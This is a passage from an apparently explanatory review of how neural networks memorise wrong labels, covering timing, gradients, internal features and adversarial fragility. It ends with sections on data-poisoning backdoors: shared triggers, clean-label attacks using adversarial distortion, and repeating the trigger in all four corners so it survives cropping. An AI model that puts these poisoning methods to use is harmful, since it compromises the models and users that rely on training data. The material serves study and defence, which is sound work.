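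In a test on real pictures, Han and colleagues trained a deeper network on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels fell and then climbed to 100%. They used SHAP to estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. After 1 and 41 passes through the data, the important pixels traced wings and the outlines of cars. After 81 and 121 passes, they were scattered, and many lay in the background.

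### Timing memorisation on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured when each stage happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They spread the wrong labels evenly over the nine incorrect digits. Training lasted 200 *epochs*, or passes through the data, in batches of 256 images. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The figures below are averages over ten runs at each noise rate.

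| Wrong labels | Mislabelled examples given their true class at epoch 5 | Peak test accuracy (average epoch) | 10% of wrong labels memorised | 50% memorised | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% (5.6) | epoch 11.0 | epoch 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% (4.9) | epoch 12.0 | epoch 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% (4.1) | epoch 11.8 | epoch 20.9 | 43.0% |
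| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% (3.1) | epoch 10.3 | epoch 23.2 | 20.0% |

With 80% of the labels wrong, the network still classified 86.3% of test digits correctly at its peak, because the errors were spread evenly and the true digit remained the most common label in each class. The best time to stop training was at this peak, several epochs before the network had fitted a tenth of the wrong labels. Test accuracy then fell as memorisation progressed, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised 96–98% of the wrong labels.

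Finding that moment is easy with correctly labelled test data and harder without it. Baygorrea and Gomes tried a rule that uses only the network's predictions. It stops training when statistical complexity peaks. This measure is low when predictions are uniform or certain and high in between. The rule did about as well as established ones when up to 40% of labels were wrong. At 60% and above, the peak came after memorisation had begun, and stopping there lost much more accuracy.

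A network can also match a wrong label without having memorised it. In a further experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of each digit's labels to the next digit, so that some 3s were labelled 4. After one epoch the network gave 21% of the mislabelled examples their wrong label, but it also answered "4" for many correctly labelled 3s. They calculated that such confusion alone would lead the network to match 19.4% of the wrong labels. After correcting for this, they found that memorisation reached 10% at about epoch 7.

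When every training label was wrong, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Each label was drawn evenly from the nine wrong digits. These labels still carried information about the true digit because they never matched it, and the network learned not to predict it. With labels drawn from all ten digits, accuracy was 10.1%. The study tested one small architecture on two simple image sets, and all the label errors were artificial.

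### The spread of the gradients

Memorisation also changes how the gradients of individual examples are distributed. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, computed the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the network's last layer, subtracted the average gradient, and measured how many directions the remainders spread over. If a share $\pi_k$ of their total variance lies along the $k$-th principal direction, the *effective rank* is

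$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\Big).$$

The effective rank is 10 when variance is spread equally over ten directions, and close to 1 when nearly all of it lies along one direction.

ResNet18, an image network with 18 layers, was trained on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with different shares of wrong labels. The effective rank rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels and fell after it had fitted them. Its peak was 28.9 with the original labels, 62.7 with 20% wrong labels and 97.1 with 60%. Pictures with similar content but different wrong labels pull the last layer in different directions, many of which correctly labelled pictures rarely use.

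To find out which examples caused the rise, Bathula and Joshi removed one example at a time at the peak and recalculated the rank. With half the labels wrong, 95% of the 100 examples that added most to the rank were mislabelled. On the version of CIFAR-10N that keeps the worst human answer, the share was 94.4%, although only about 40% of the examples tested were mislabelled. For a vision transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to images, the share was 69%.

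Unusual pictures with correct labels might also have produced such gradients, so Bathula and Joshi compared the correctly labelled pictures with the highest loss against mislabelled pictures that the network had already memorised. On average, each memorised picture raised the rank by 0.075, while the high-loss pictures with correct labels slightly lowered it. The researchers acknowledge that high loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but the result makes it less likely that the rank simply reflects how hard a picture is.

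The measure is much less useful for sorting a whole dataset. For the human errors, a randomly chosen mislabelled picture ranked above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The measure is also better evidence of how memorisation proceeds than a signal for when to stop training. The researchers identified the start of the rise and its peak only after each run had finished. On CIFAR-10N, the rise began on average 29 epochs before test accuracy dropped, but this lead varied considerably between runs and architectures.

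### Restricting the direction of each step

If memorisation depends on the directions in which training moves the weights, blocking some of them might slow it down. Mai (2026), in *Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics*, tested a method called OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each gradient $g$ that is parallel to the current weights $w$:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{g \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

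The part of the gradient that OrthoGrad removes can only make the weights longer or shorter. In a linear classifier, longer weights make every prediction more confident without changing any answer. Mai hypothesises that the current weights point in directions that training has already reinforced, and that taking out the removed part prevents training from repeatedly amplifying those directions. OrthoGrad then restores the gradient to its original length and passes it to Adam.

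OrthoGrad removes the part of the gradient that is parallel to the network's weights. On 500 MNIST digits with 30% wrong labels, it raised the test accuracy of a small convolutional network from 52.2% to 69.0%. Training accuracy fell from 96.8% to 71.2%, and the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels. A network without convolutions improved less, from 64.0% to 67.7%. With 48,000 digits, the ordinary gradients were already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so OrthoGrad had little to remove. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 20% wrong labels, OrthoGrad changed how memorisation progressed in some runs, but the network still memorised the wrong labels in the end.

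### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu found the opposite order in networks trained on modular arithmetic, which memorised wrong answers before they fitted correct ones. This happened in small and large networks and with four optimisers. The gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong. They trained the networks on *full batches*, meaning that every step used the entire training set.

Their explanation compares how much one step helps each group. Let $G_c$ be the sum of the gradients from the $n_c$ correct examples and $G_w$ the sum from the $n_w$ mislabelled ones. For a small step, the average fall in loss per example is proportional to

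$$r_c = \frac{G_c \cdot (G_c + G_w)}{n_c}, \qquad r_w = \frac{G_w \cdot (G_c + G_w)}{n_w}.$$

Liu and Lu observed that early in training, $G_c$ and $G_w$ partly opposed each other, but a step still lowered the loss of both groups. When the mislabelled group is small, its total improvement is spread over few examples, so each can improve more. Suppose there are 90 correct and 10 mislabelled examples, $G_c$ and $G_w$ have squared lengths of 100 and 30, and their dot product is $-10$. Then $r_c = (100-10)/90 = 1$ and $r_w = (30-10)/10 = 2$, so the mislabelled examples improve twice as fast as the correct ones on average.

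Having few mislabelled examples is not enough to produce this result, as the linear classifier from the previous section shows. With inputs $y_i\mu + \xi_i$, zero starting weights and private patterns that do not overlap, the two rates are

$$r_c = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\|\xi\|^2 + (n_c - n_w)\|\mu\|^2\big), \qquad r_w = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\|\xi\|^2 - (n_c - n_w)\|\mu\|^2\big).$$

As long as most labels are correct, $r_w$ is smaller than $r_c$, however few the mislabelled examples are. If the signal is strong, $r_w$ can be negative, and the network then moves away from the wrong labels at first, as in Han and colleagues' theorem. As the signal weakens, the two rates get closer.

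Modular addition has almost no easy signal. Knowing one of the two numbers tells you nothing about the remainder, and a network has to combine both in a particular way before the rule is useful. In Liu and Lu's experiments, test accuracy improved substantially only long after the networks had fitted the whole training set. With no shared feature to favour the correct answers early on, smaller effects can decide which group the network learns faster. This fits Liu and Lu's remark that the two speeds did not differ drastically, though their calculation does not establish why the network learns the wrong answers faster.

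They also report that a network trained on MNIST at first matches a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones, but that evidence is weaker. With 5% wrong labels, a three-layer network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after its first epoch, which in full-batch training is a single step. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a network that is right 2.9% of the time will match $(100 - 2.9)/9 \approx 10.8\%$ of them by chance, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the lead. After the second epoch, the network matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones. In the arithmetic task, which has 113 possible answers, a network would match less than 1% of the wrong labels by chance.

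Batch size matters too. With full batches, every wrong label contributes to each step, so their combined push recurs from step to step. Small batches contain different mislabelled examples each time, and a step that helps to memorise one batch's wrong labels usually does little for the next batch's. Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken or remove the early lead of wrong labels. However, full batches do not guarantee such a lead, since Han and colleagues' theorem also uses them and the networks it covers fit the correct labels first.

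A network should therefore learn correct labels first when many examples share a feature that is easy to learn, as in most image classification, and small batches make this order more likely. It can learn wrong labels at the same time or earlier when the rule behind the correct labels is hard to find and every training step uses all the data. Early stopping is a poor remedy in that case, because it would end training before the network has learned the rule.

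### Fresh flips at every step

Wrong labels can also reduce memorisation, as long as they keep changing. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar two-patch model in which all the original labels are correct but the signal is weak. The quantity $n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}^2$ is so small that private patterns grow faster than the signal from the start. Ordinary gradient descent then fits the training set almost perfectly through the private patterns, and the paper proves that its test error is at least 24%.

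In *label-noise gradient descent*, the training program randomly chooses a new set of labels to flip at every step, each with a small probability $q$. Huang and colleagues prove that this reduces the test error to at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, which is close to zero when $d$ is much larger than $n^2$. The training loss stays well above zero because no network can fit labels that keep changing.

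The flips help by limiting how strongly the network learns private patterns. Let $f$ be the score in favour of an example's original label. On most steps the label is right, and the update strengthens the private pattern in proportion to $\sigma(-f)$. On a flipped step, the update weakens the pattern in proportion to $\sigma(f)$. For small steps, the two effects roughly balance at $f = \ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is about 2.2 for a flip probability of $q = 0.1$. Fixed flips produce the same balance for a shared feature, but here it applies to each example separately. Huang and colleagues prove that the noise coefficients stop growing and fluctuate within a constant range. All the examples contribute to the signal at once, and most have the right label at any given step, so the signal keeps growing until it is large enough to determine the network's answers on new inputs.

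The researchers illustrate this with 200 examples, private patterns of 2,000 entries and a flip rate of 10%. Ordinary gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero but did poorly on test data. With fresh flips, the loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. The method also helped a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10 pictures to which they had added high-frequency noise, and helped more when the noise was stronger. It can need many more steps than ordinary training takes to fit the data, and the flip rate must be low enough to preserve the signal. The proof covers only a two-layer network with one particular activation function.

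A network memorises wrong labels more easily when they are fixed than when they are flipped afresh on each pass through the data. Over 100 passes, a fixed wrong label pushes the network 100 times to link the pattern unique to that example with the same wrong answer. With fresh flips at a rate of 10%, the example's label is wrong about 10 times and right about 90 times. Wrong labels stored in a dataset are fixed, whether they come from an annotator's mistakes or an attacker's choices.

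## What memorised wrong labels do to a network's features

A network could memorise a wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, in two ways. It may overwrite the features that distinguish cats from dogs, or it may keep them and add an exception for that picture. Its output for the picture is the same in both cases, so the difference is visible only inside the network.

Let $z(x)$ be the activations of a hidden layer for the input $x$, and let $h$ be the rest of the network, so that the output is $h(z(x))$. If memorisation has overwritten the features, $z(x)$ no longer contains enough information to recover the true class. If it has added an exception, $z(x)$ still contains that information, but $h$ overrides it. Researchers test whether the information is present by training a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on $z(x)$ without changing the network. They also alter the activations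 directly and record which answers change.

In the two-layer model from *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, the network memorises wrong labels as exceptions. Each filter learns patterns specific to individual examples but keeps a positive signal coefficient. However, that model's inputs already contain the signal. A deep network has to build its features during training, so memorisation could also make it lose them.

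### Addition problems with wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on two tasks in which the correct answer follows from known steps. In the first, the model added two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The researchers gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a random wrong answer that differed from the right one in every digit, so that no partly correct addition could produce it. In the second, the model learned facts about invented people and answered questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The wrong answers in this task named a random person. Both models learned to reproduce almost all the wrong answers, and they still answered almost all the correctly labelled training examples and new questions correctly.

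Du and colleagues applied the addition model's output step to its earlier layers to read off the first digit of training sums whose wrong answers the model had memorised. One layer before the last, the prediction matched the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. In the last layer, those figures were close to 0% and 100%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. In the two-fact task, a probe on a middle layer recovered the correct person for over 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by chance.

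The memorised answers also depended on the correct intermediate steps. To find the crush of Adam's mentor, a model must first identify the mentor, but it could memorise a wrong answer from the wording of the question alone. Du and colleagues removed the directions in a layer's activations from which a probe could identify the mentor. This lowered the probability of correct answers to new questions and, to a lesser extent, of the memorised wrong answers. They also disabled the attention heads that pass each part of the question on to later steps, which badly impaired correct answers but only mildly impaired memorised ones. A lookup table keyed on the exact question would have failed completely, so the model must spread each exception over several parts of the input.

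In the addition model, Du and colleagues traced exceptions to individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly when the sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, a rough rule for narrowing down the answer. Its activation for 3536 + 4028 = 7564 was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 after the model had memorised the training set's wrong answer, 6108. Its response to other sums became noisier but kept the same overall pattern. Du and colleagues call such exceptions to a neuron's usual rule *outlier heuristics*. When they restored the pre-memorisation activations in the higher layers, the model lost much of its ability to produce the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

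This is strong evidence for addition, but it comes from small models trained on data with few, random errors. The results were similar with 2% and 10% wrong answers, and Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse if the rate rises far enough.

### A rule underneath 80% wrong answers

On modular arithmetic, a rule can survive a much higher rate. Liu and Lu trained their networks on addition modulo $P = 113$ with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. At that rate, the networks' answers to new questions were poor. The researchers could look for the rule inside the networks because mathematicians know one way for a network to compute it. Each neuron's weights follow a wave with frequency $\omega$ over the possible inputs $a$ and $b$ and the possible answers $c$. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score of $c$ includes

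$$2\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{P}+\alpha\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{P}+\beta\Big)\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{P}+\alpha+\beta\Big).$$

Multiplying this out gives the term $\tfrac12\cos\big(2\pi\omega(a+b-c)/P\big)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. The other terms depend on the offsets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and largely cancel across many neurons with different offsets.

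Liu and Lu's networks used a different activation function but learned similar waves. For each neuron, the researchers kept only the strongest frequency. The filtered network was almost perfect on new questions, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. A second network, built from the discarded frequencies, reproduced many of the wrong answers and did poorly on new questions. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the exceptions it had memorised interfered with its use of that rule.

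The filter works because the researchers knew what form the rule would take. Liu and Lu also tried a method that works without that knowledge and sorts whole neurons into a group for the rule and a group for memorisation. It improved accuracy on new questions by much less than the filter did, because the same neurons often serve both purposes.

### What image networks retain

In *Towards Harnessing Feature Embedding for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 45% of the labels wrong, mostly through confusion between particular pairs of classes. After 30 epochs, the network made many wrong predictions, but the activations of its last hidden layer still grouped pictures by their true class. The researchers concluded that early in training, features resist wrong labels better than predictions do. By the end of training,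 the network had fitted the wrong labels and often gave different answers for pictures from the same group.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether features still hold up better once memorisation is complete. They trained each network until it fitted nearly all of its partly random labels, or for 500 epochs. Their probe uses the same labels as the network, including the wrong ones. For each label, it finds the main directions in which the activations of the training examples with that label vary. It then assigns a new input to the class whose directions best fit the input's activations.

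In the hardest case short of fully random labels, the researchers redrew 80% of the labels at random, which left about 72% of all labels wrong. On handwritten digits, the network classified 34% of test images correctly, while the probe classified over 80% correctly from the network's later layers. On pictures of clothing, the network got 25% right and the probe got about 75% right from the best layer. The probe is too simple to memorise individual examples, so it depends on what the examples with each label have in common. With ten classes, about 28% of the pictures of a given digit still had the right label and about 8% had each of the wrong ones, so the right label was still the most common.

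When only some of the labels were random, a probe on at least one layer was more accurate than the network in every case except an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels redrawn. The probe's advantage usually grew with the share of wrong labels. On handwritten digits, the best probe was 11% more accurate than the network, in relative terms, when 20% of the labels were redrawn, and 160% more accurate when 80% were.

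Ketha and Ramaswamy also gave the probe the true labels of the training pictures. It then reached 95% on handwritten digits, even for a network trained on entirely random labels. Memorisation therefore did not destroy the information about the true classes, but this is weaker evidence that the network learned useful features, because a simple classifier can do well on the raw pixels of these digits. Probes on hidden layers often did better than probes on the raw input. This is better evidence of learning, since it means training had made the true classes easier to separate even when most labels were wrong.

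### Where the exceptions sit

Engineers could remove memorised wrong labels by resetting a few layers if the memorisation were confined to those layers. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) supports this idea. The researchers trained a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels shuffled, and measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes at each layer. In the early layers, mislabelled pictures still lay near others of their true class, but the last few layers had regrouped them by their wrong labels. When the researchers reset only the final convolutional layer to its state from earlier in training, the network regained over 90% of the test accuracy it would have had with early stopping.

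Maini and colleagues reached a different conclusion with nine-layer networks and 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10. Resetting the final layers to their state earlier in training barely affected the memorised labels, even when the network had learned less than a fifth of them by then. They then reset one layer at a time to its random starting values and retrained it on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, although the new layer had never trained on those pictures. The other layers must have retained enough information to produce those labels.

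The network's answers for mislabelled pictures depended on small groups of neurons. For each of 2,000 training pictures, Maini and colleagues switched off the most important neurons one by one until the network's answer changed. In convolutional layers, they switched off a whole channel, which is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. Changing the answer took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The critical neurons were scattered over many layers and tended to be in the same layers for both kinds of picture.

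Maini and colleagues could also choose in advance which neurons would store the exceptions. During training, they kept some neurons always active and assigned each picture a few others that were active only for that picture. Switching off the second group after training cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the pictures behind this drop were unusual, ambiguous or in fact mislabelled in the original dataset.

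These findings conflict less than they appear to. Stephenson and colleagues measured whether correct answers returned, while Maini and colleagues measured whether wrong answers disappeared. Stephenson and colleagues' network also had five times the share of shuffled labels and ten times as many classes. Ketha and Ramaswamy dispute that the true classes are lost in the late layers, since their probes could often recover them there without any resetting. But a layer can make classes harder to separate without erasing them. The addition model is consistent with this, because for its exceptions it used correct intermediate steps from earlier layers and overrode the answer only at the end.

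### How exceptions make a classifier fragile

Even if memorising a wrong label leaves the network's features intact, it can change the output for inputs close to the mislabelled example. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) describes a small "basin of attraction" around each mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. With enough data, these regions can take up almost none of the input space and still come close to every possible input. Test accuracy is then high, but a small, well-chosen change to almost any input produces an error.

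Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $r$ cover a share $c$ of all inputs, that each ball contains inputs of only one class, and that a random input falls into any given ball with probability at least $q$. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the classifier fits all $n$ training labels. A training example is then a mislabelled one inside a given ball with probability at least $\eta q$. The chance that at least one ball contains no mislabelled example is at most

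$$N(1-\eta q)^n \le N e^{-n\eta q},$$

which is below $\delta$ once $n \ge \frac{1}{\eta q}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$. Any two points in a ball are at most $2r$ apart. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a share $c$ of all inputs therefore lies within $2r$ of a point that the classifier gets wrong. For example, if 100 equally likely balls cover all the inputs and 1% of the labels are wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable with 95% probability. The classifier could still be right about every other point, with a test error of zero.

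Real photographs may not fall into such neat balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, drop the requirement that each ball contain one class and be reasonably full. They take any bounded region that contains a share $M$ of the inputs, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If

$$n \ge \frac{8N}{M\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

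then with probability at least $1-\delta$, changes of size at most $\rho$ can fool the classifier on at least $M/4$ of all inputs. A simplified argument shows where the quarter comes from. With two classes, one of them makes up at least $M/2$. Ignore every ball that contains less than $M/(4N)$ of that class. The ignored balls contain less than $M/4$ in total, so at least $M/4$ remains, in balls full enough that each will probably receive a mislabelled example.

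The theorem applies to any classifier that fits all its labels, but Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would need more than $10^{784}$ images to explain the fragility that researchers observe with 50,000 handwritten digits. A better proof cannot remove this problem in general. Paleka and Sanyal construct a case in which a classifier fits a number of noisy examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, yet still resists small changes almost everywhere because each exception is tiny. Real networks are fragile with far fewer examples, so their exceptions must be larger than fitting the labels requires. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that a network can spread an exception into regions with no training data, where a small change to a neighbouring input can reach it.

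Sanyal and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment with 4,000 training images, which they made by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. They then flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the images in each class were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it was hard to make it misclassify images through small, targeted changes. With stronger noise, the network memorised the wrong labels. At one noise level and a range of flip rates, test error stayed near zero while error on images altered in this way rose sharply. Most of the altered images that the network misclassified lay close to mislabelled training images in its last hidden layer.

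Networks trained on correct labels have this fragility too. A common defence, *adversarial training*, trains the network on inputs altered to fool it, which makes some wrong labels harder to memorise. Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the labels in the handwritten digit set. A normally trained network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomised labels. Randomising should have made about 8,100 labels wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

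### Why choosing the flips gains an attacker little here

An attacker who wants to make a model less robust in general gains little from choosing which labels to change. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform noise, which flips labels at random, makes at least half as many inputs vulnerable as an attacker who can mislabel any inputs, if the permitted change to an input is twice as large under uniform noise and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

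Suppose the poisoner places $k$ wrong labels. Each one makes the inputs within a distance $\rho$ vulnerable, so together they affect at most $k$ balls. At least half of the affected inputs lie in balls that each contain a share of the total on the order of $1/k$ or more. Random flips land in all of these balls after on the order of $k \ln k$ wrong labels, for the same reason that a collector who buys random cards gets many duplicates before completing a set. For $k = 1{,}000$, $\ln k$ is about 7. A random flip may land near the edge of a ball, but it is still within $2\rho$ of every other point in the ball, which is why the theorem doubles the distance.

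Human labelling errors reduced robustness less than uniform noise did. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, of which about 9% and 40% were wrong, and on labels with uniform noise at the same rates. Uniform noise made the networks easier to fool on both datasets. With human errors, the CIFAR-10 network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Annotators make more mistakes on unusual pictures, which have few others close to them, so memorising a wrong label for one of them affects fewer inputs.

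### When exceptions start to damage features

Random errors mostly leave the features intact, but systematic errors can remove the push to learn them. In the earlier example with 100 huskies and 100 wolves, labelling 20 huskies "wolf" cut the first push towards the husky's own features from 100 to 60. With 50 huskies labelled "wolf", that push would be zero. Spreading the same 50 wrong labels evenly over nine other classes would leave a push of about 44.

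A network's size partly determines how many wrong labels its features can withstand. Liu and Lu found that test error was highest for networks just large enough to fit all the training labels, and fell again for larger ones. They suggest that learning the rule and memorising the exceptions compete more strongly when capacity is limited. Weight decay reduces effective capacity, which moves the peak in test error to larger networks. But the capacity that protects the features also lets the network memorise the wrong labels, which makes it fragile.

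Training time matters for the same reason. In Sanyal and colleagues' two-digit experiment, the network had learned the correct labels by step 20, and few small changes to the input could fool it. By step 160, it had memorised the wrong labels and was much easier to fool. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, a network needs long training to learn the rule. Liu and Lu trained theirs for 200,000 epochs.

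### Why this fragility is not yet a backdoor

Sanyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could insert wrong labels to make a model fragile without lowering its test accuracy. The attacker would still have no trigger. For a fragile classifier $f$, most inputs $x$ with true class $y$ have *some* small change $d_x$ that causes an error:

$$\text{for most } x \text{ there is a small } d_x \text{ with } f(x + d_x) \neq y.$$

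A backdoor needs one fixed pattern $v$ that works for most inputs and always gives the same answer:

$$\text{there is one } v \text{ such that, for most } x,\ f(x + v) = y_{\text{target}}.$$

When the wrong labels are random, the change $d_x$ depends on which mislabelled examples are near $x$, and the network's resulting answer depends on those examples' labels. An attacker would therefore have to search for a new change for each input, and would usually need access to the model.

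In the linear classifier, a memorised private pattern can work almost like a trigger. If the classifier has memorised a wrong label through $\xi_i$, adding all of $\xi_i$ to a new input of the same true class will usually produce the same wrong answer. But $\xi_i$ is everything that distinguishes one photograph from the rest of its class. In the earlier example with 100 training examples, its squared length was five times that of the signal, so adding it would amount to laying one photograph over another. This much of the pattern is needed because the classifier learned the response from only one training example.

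## Why a shared trigger turns wrong labels into a backdoor

Suppose that the mislabelled examples have something in common. Of the 1,000 examples in the linear model, 950 are correctly labelled as before. The other 50 belong to class $-1$, have the label $+1$, and all contain the same pattern $v$, which is as long as one private pattern:

$$x_i = -\mu + \xi_i + v, \qquad \tilde{y}_i = +1.$$

At the start of training, each private pattern gets a push of 0.5 from its own example. The shared pattern gets 0.5 from each of the 50 examples, or 25 in total. If we ignore small overlaps between private patterns, the 50 examples keep equal weights throughout training, so the ratio stays at 50 to 1. When $v$ adds 5 to the score of a mislabelled example, that example's private pattern adds only 0.1.

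Let $s = w \cdot v$ be the amount the trigger adds to the score, and let $m$ be the margin. If we ignore the private patterns, each of the 50 examples has a score of $s - m$, so the classifier gives it the wrong label once $s$ exceeds $m$. The classifier then has a backdoor, because a new input of class $-1$ gets the same score and the same wrong label if it contains $v$, but gets a score of $-m$ and the right label if it doesn't. If the 50 examples had no pattern in common, the classifier would take about 50 times as long to fit them, and its answers for other inputs would hardly change.

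The triggered examples must share a label as well as a pattern. If half of them came from class $+1$ and had the label $-1$, the two halves would push on $v$ in opposite directions by 12.5 each, and the pushes would cancel. A linear classifier would then have to memorise all 50 examples individually.

Deep networks fit triggered examples early too. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, reports that an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 under three attacks learned the poisoned examples quickly. The network forgot them less often when there were more of them and when the trigger was stronger. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments, wrong labels without a common pattern took much longer to learn, and the network needed at least ten epochs to memorise a tenth of them.

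### What the wrong label contributes

If we instead add $v$ to 50 correctly labelled examples of class $+1$, so that $x_i = \mu + \xi_i + v$, the first push on $v$ is again 25, but it soon shrinks because the classifier learns to predict these labels from the signal. The weight of each triggered example is now $\sigma(-m-s)$, whereas with a wrong label it was $\sigma(m-s)$. At a margin of 3, before the classifier has learned much about the trigger, the push on $v$ is about 2.4, compared with about 48 from 50 wrong labels.

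More training does not help the attacker. All 1,000 examples push the weights along the signal $\mu$, each at least as hard as a triggered example pushes them along $v$. If $v$ and $\mu$ have the same length, $s$ can never exceed $m/20$. A triggered input of class $-1$ then scores at most $-m + m/20$, so the classifier still gets it right. To change the prediction, an attacker would have to make the trigger more than 20 times stronger at test time.

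Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, give the same explanation for deep networks. A relabelled picture looks almost like the original, which belongs to another class, so the network has to rely heavily on the trigger to tell them apart. They also tried to weaken this reliance by relabelling only some of the triggered pictures and leaving the rest with their true labels, so that the network would give the attacker's class a probability of at most about 60%. These attacks succeeded about as often as the usual ones or more often, but a single trigger was sometimes too weak, so they combined several.

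### Making correctly labelled pictures harder

Turner and colleagues compared wrong and correct labels on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. With wrong labels, 75 pictures containing the trigger (0.15% of the training set) produced a very effective backdoor. With correct labels, fewer than 300 such pictures had no useful effect, and even 1,250 had little.

They then distorted the pictures before adding the trigger. Their more successful method uses a separately trained network with parameters $\theta$ and looks for the small change to a picture that most increases that network's loss on the correct label:

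$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird in a picture labelled "bird". With 75 distorted pictures, the trigger worked more than half the time for half of the classes. Accuracy on normal pictures did not noticeably change.

The linear model suggests why this works. If the distortion turns the signal in a picture from $\mu$ into something like $-\mu$, the input becomes $-\mu + \xi_i + v$ with the label $+1$, which is the mislabelled example from the start of this section. The gradient depends only on the input and the recorded label, so it is the same whether someone changed the label or the features that would have supported it.

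Turner and colleagues checked what the network relied on by measuring its loss on 300 poisoned pictures of cars. With the trigger, the loss was no higher than on clean pictures throughout training. Without the trigger, it stayed high to the end, so the network had not learned to recognise these pictures as cars. When all 5,000 pictures of a class contained the trigger, the network misclassified every normal test picture of that class.

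A second method, which used an image generator to blend each picture with one from another class, worked less well. Turner and colleagues suspect that the blends were too blurry to show clear features of any class. The network can fit such a picture by learning only a weak link between trigger and label, which is not enough to override a sharp picture of something else. Adding random noise to the pictures supported this idea, since a little noise usually strengthened the attack and a lot ruined it. In the linear model, any $s$ above zero gives a picture with no signal its label, but the trigger works on new pictures only if $s$ is above $m$.

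The trigger also has to stay the same from picture to picture during training. Many training programs crop and flip pictures at random, and this cropping and flipping made a trigger in one corner nearly useless. Repeating the pattern in all four corners worked, and worked better with cropping and flipping than without.

Later experiments also found that wrong labels make backdoors stronger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 in several ways. The network still classified 11% and 13% of triggered test pictures correctly after two relabelling attacks, 42% after a clean-label attack using the distortion above, and 72% after a clean-label attack without it. *HalluProbe* (2026) also describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker. Attackers can sometimes find difficult examples instead of making them. According to *Trigger Value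 Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), earlier work on malware detectors found that harmless programs carry a trigger better if they resemble malware.

### A backdoor from twenty correct labels

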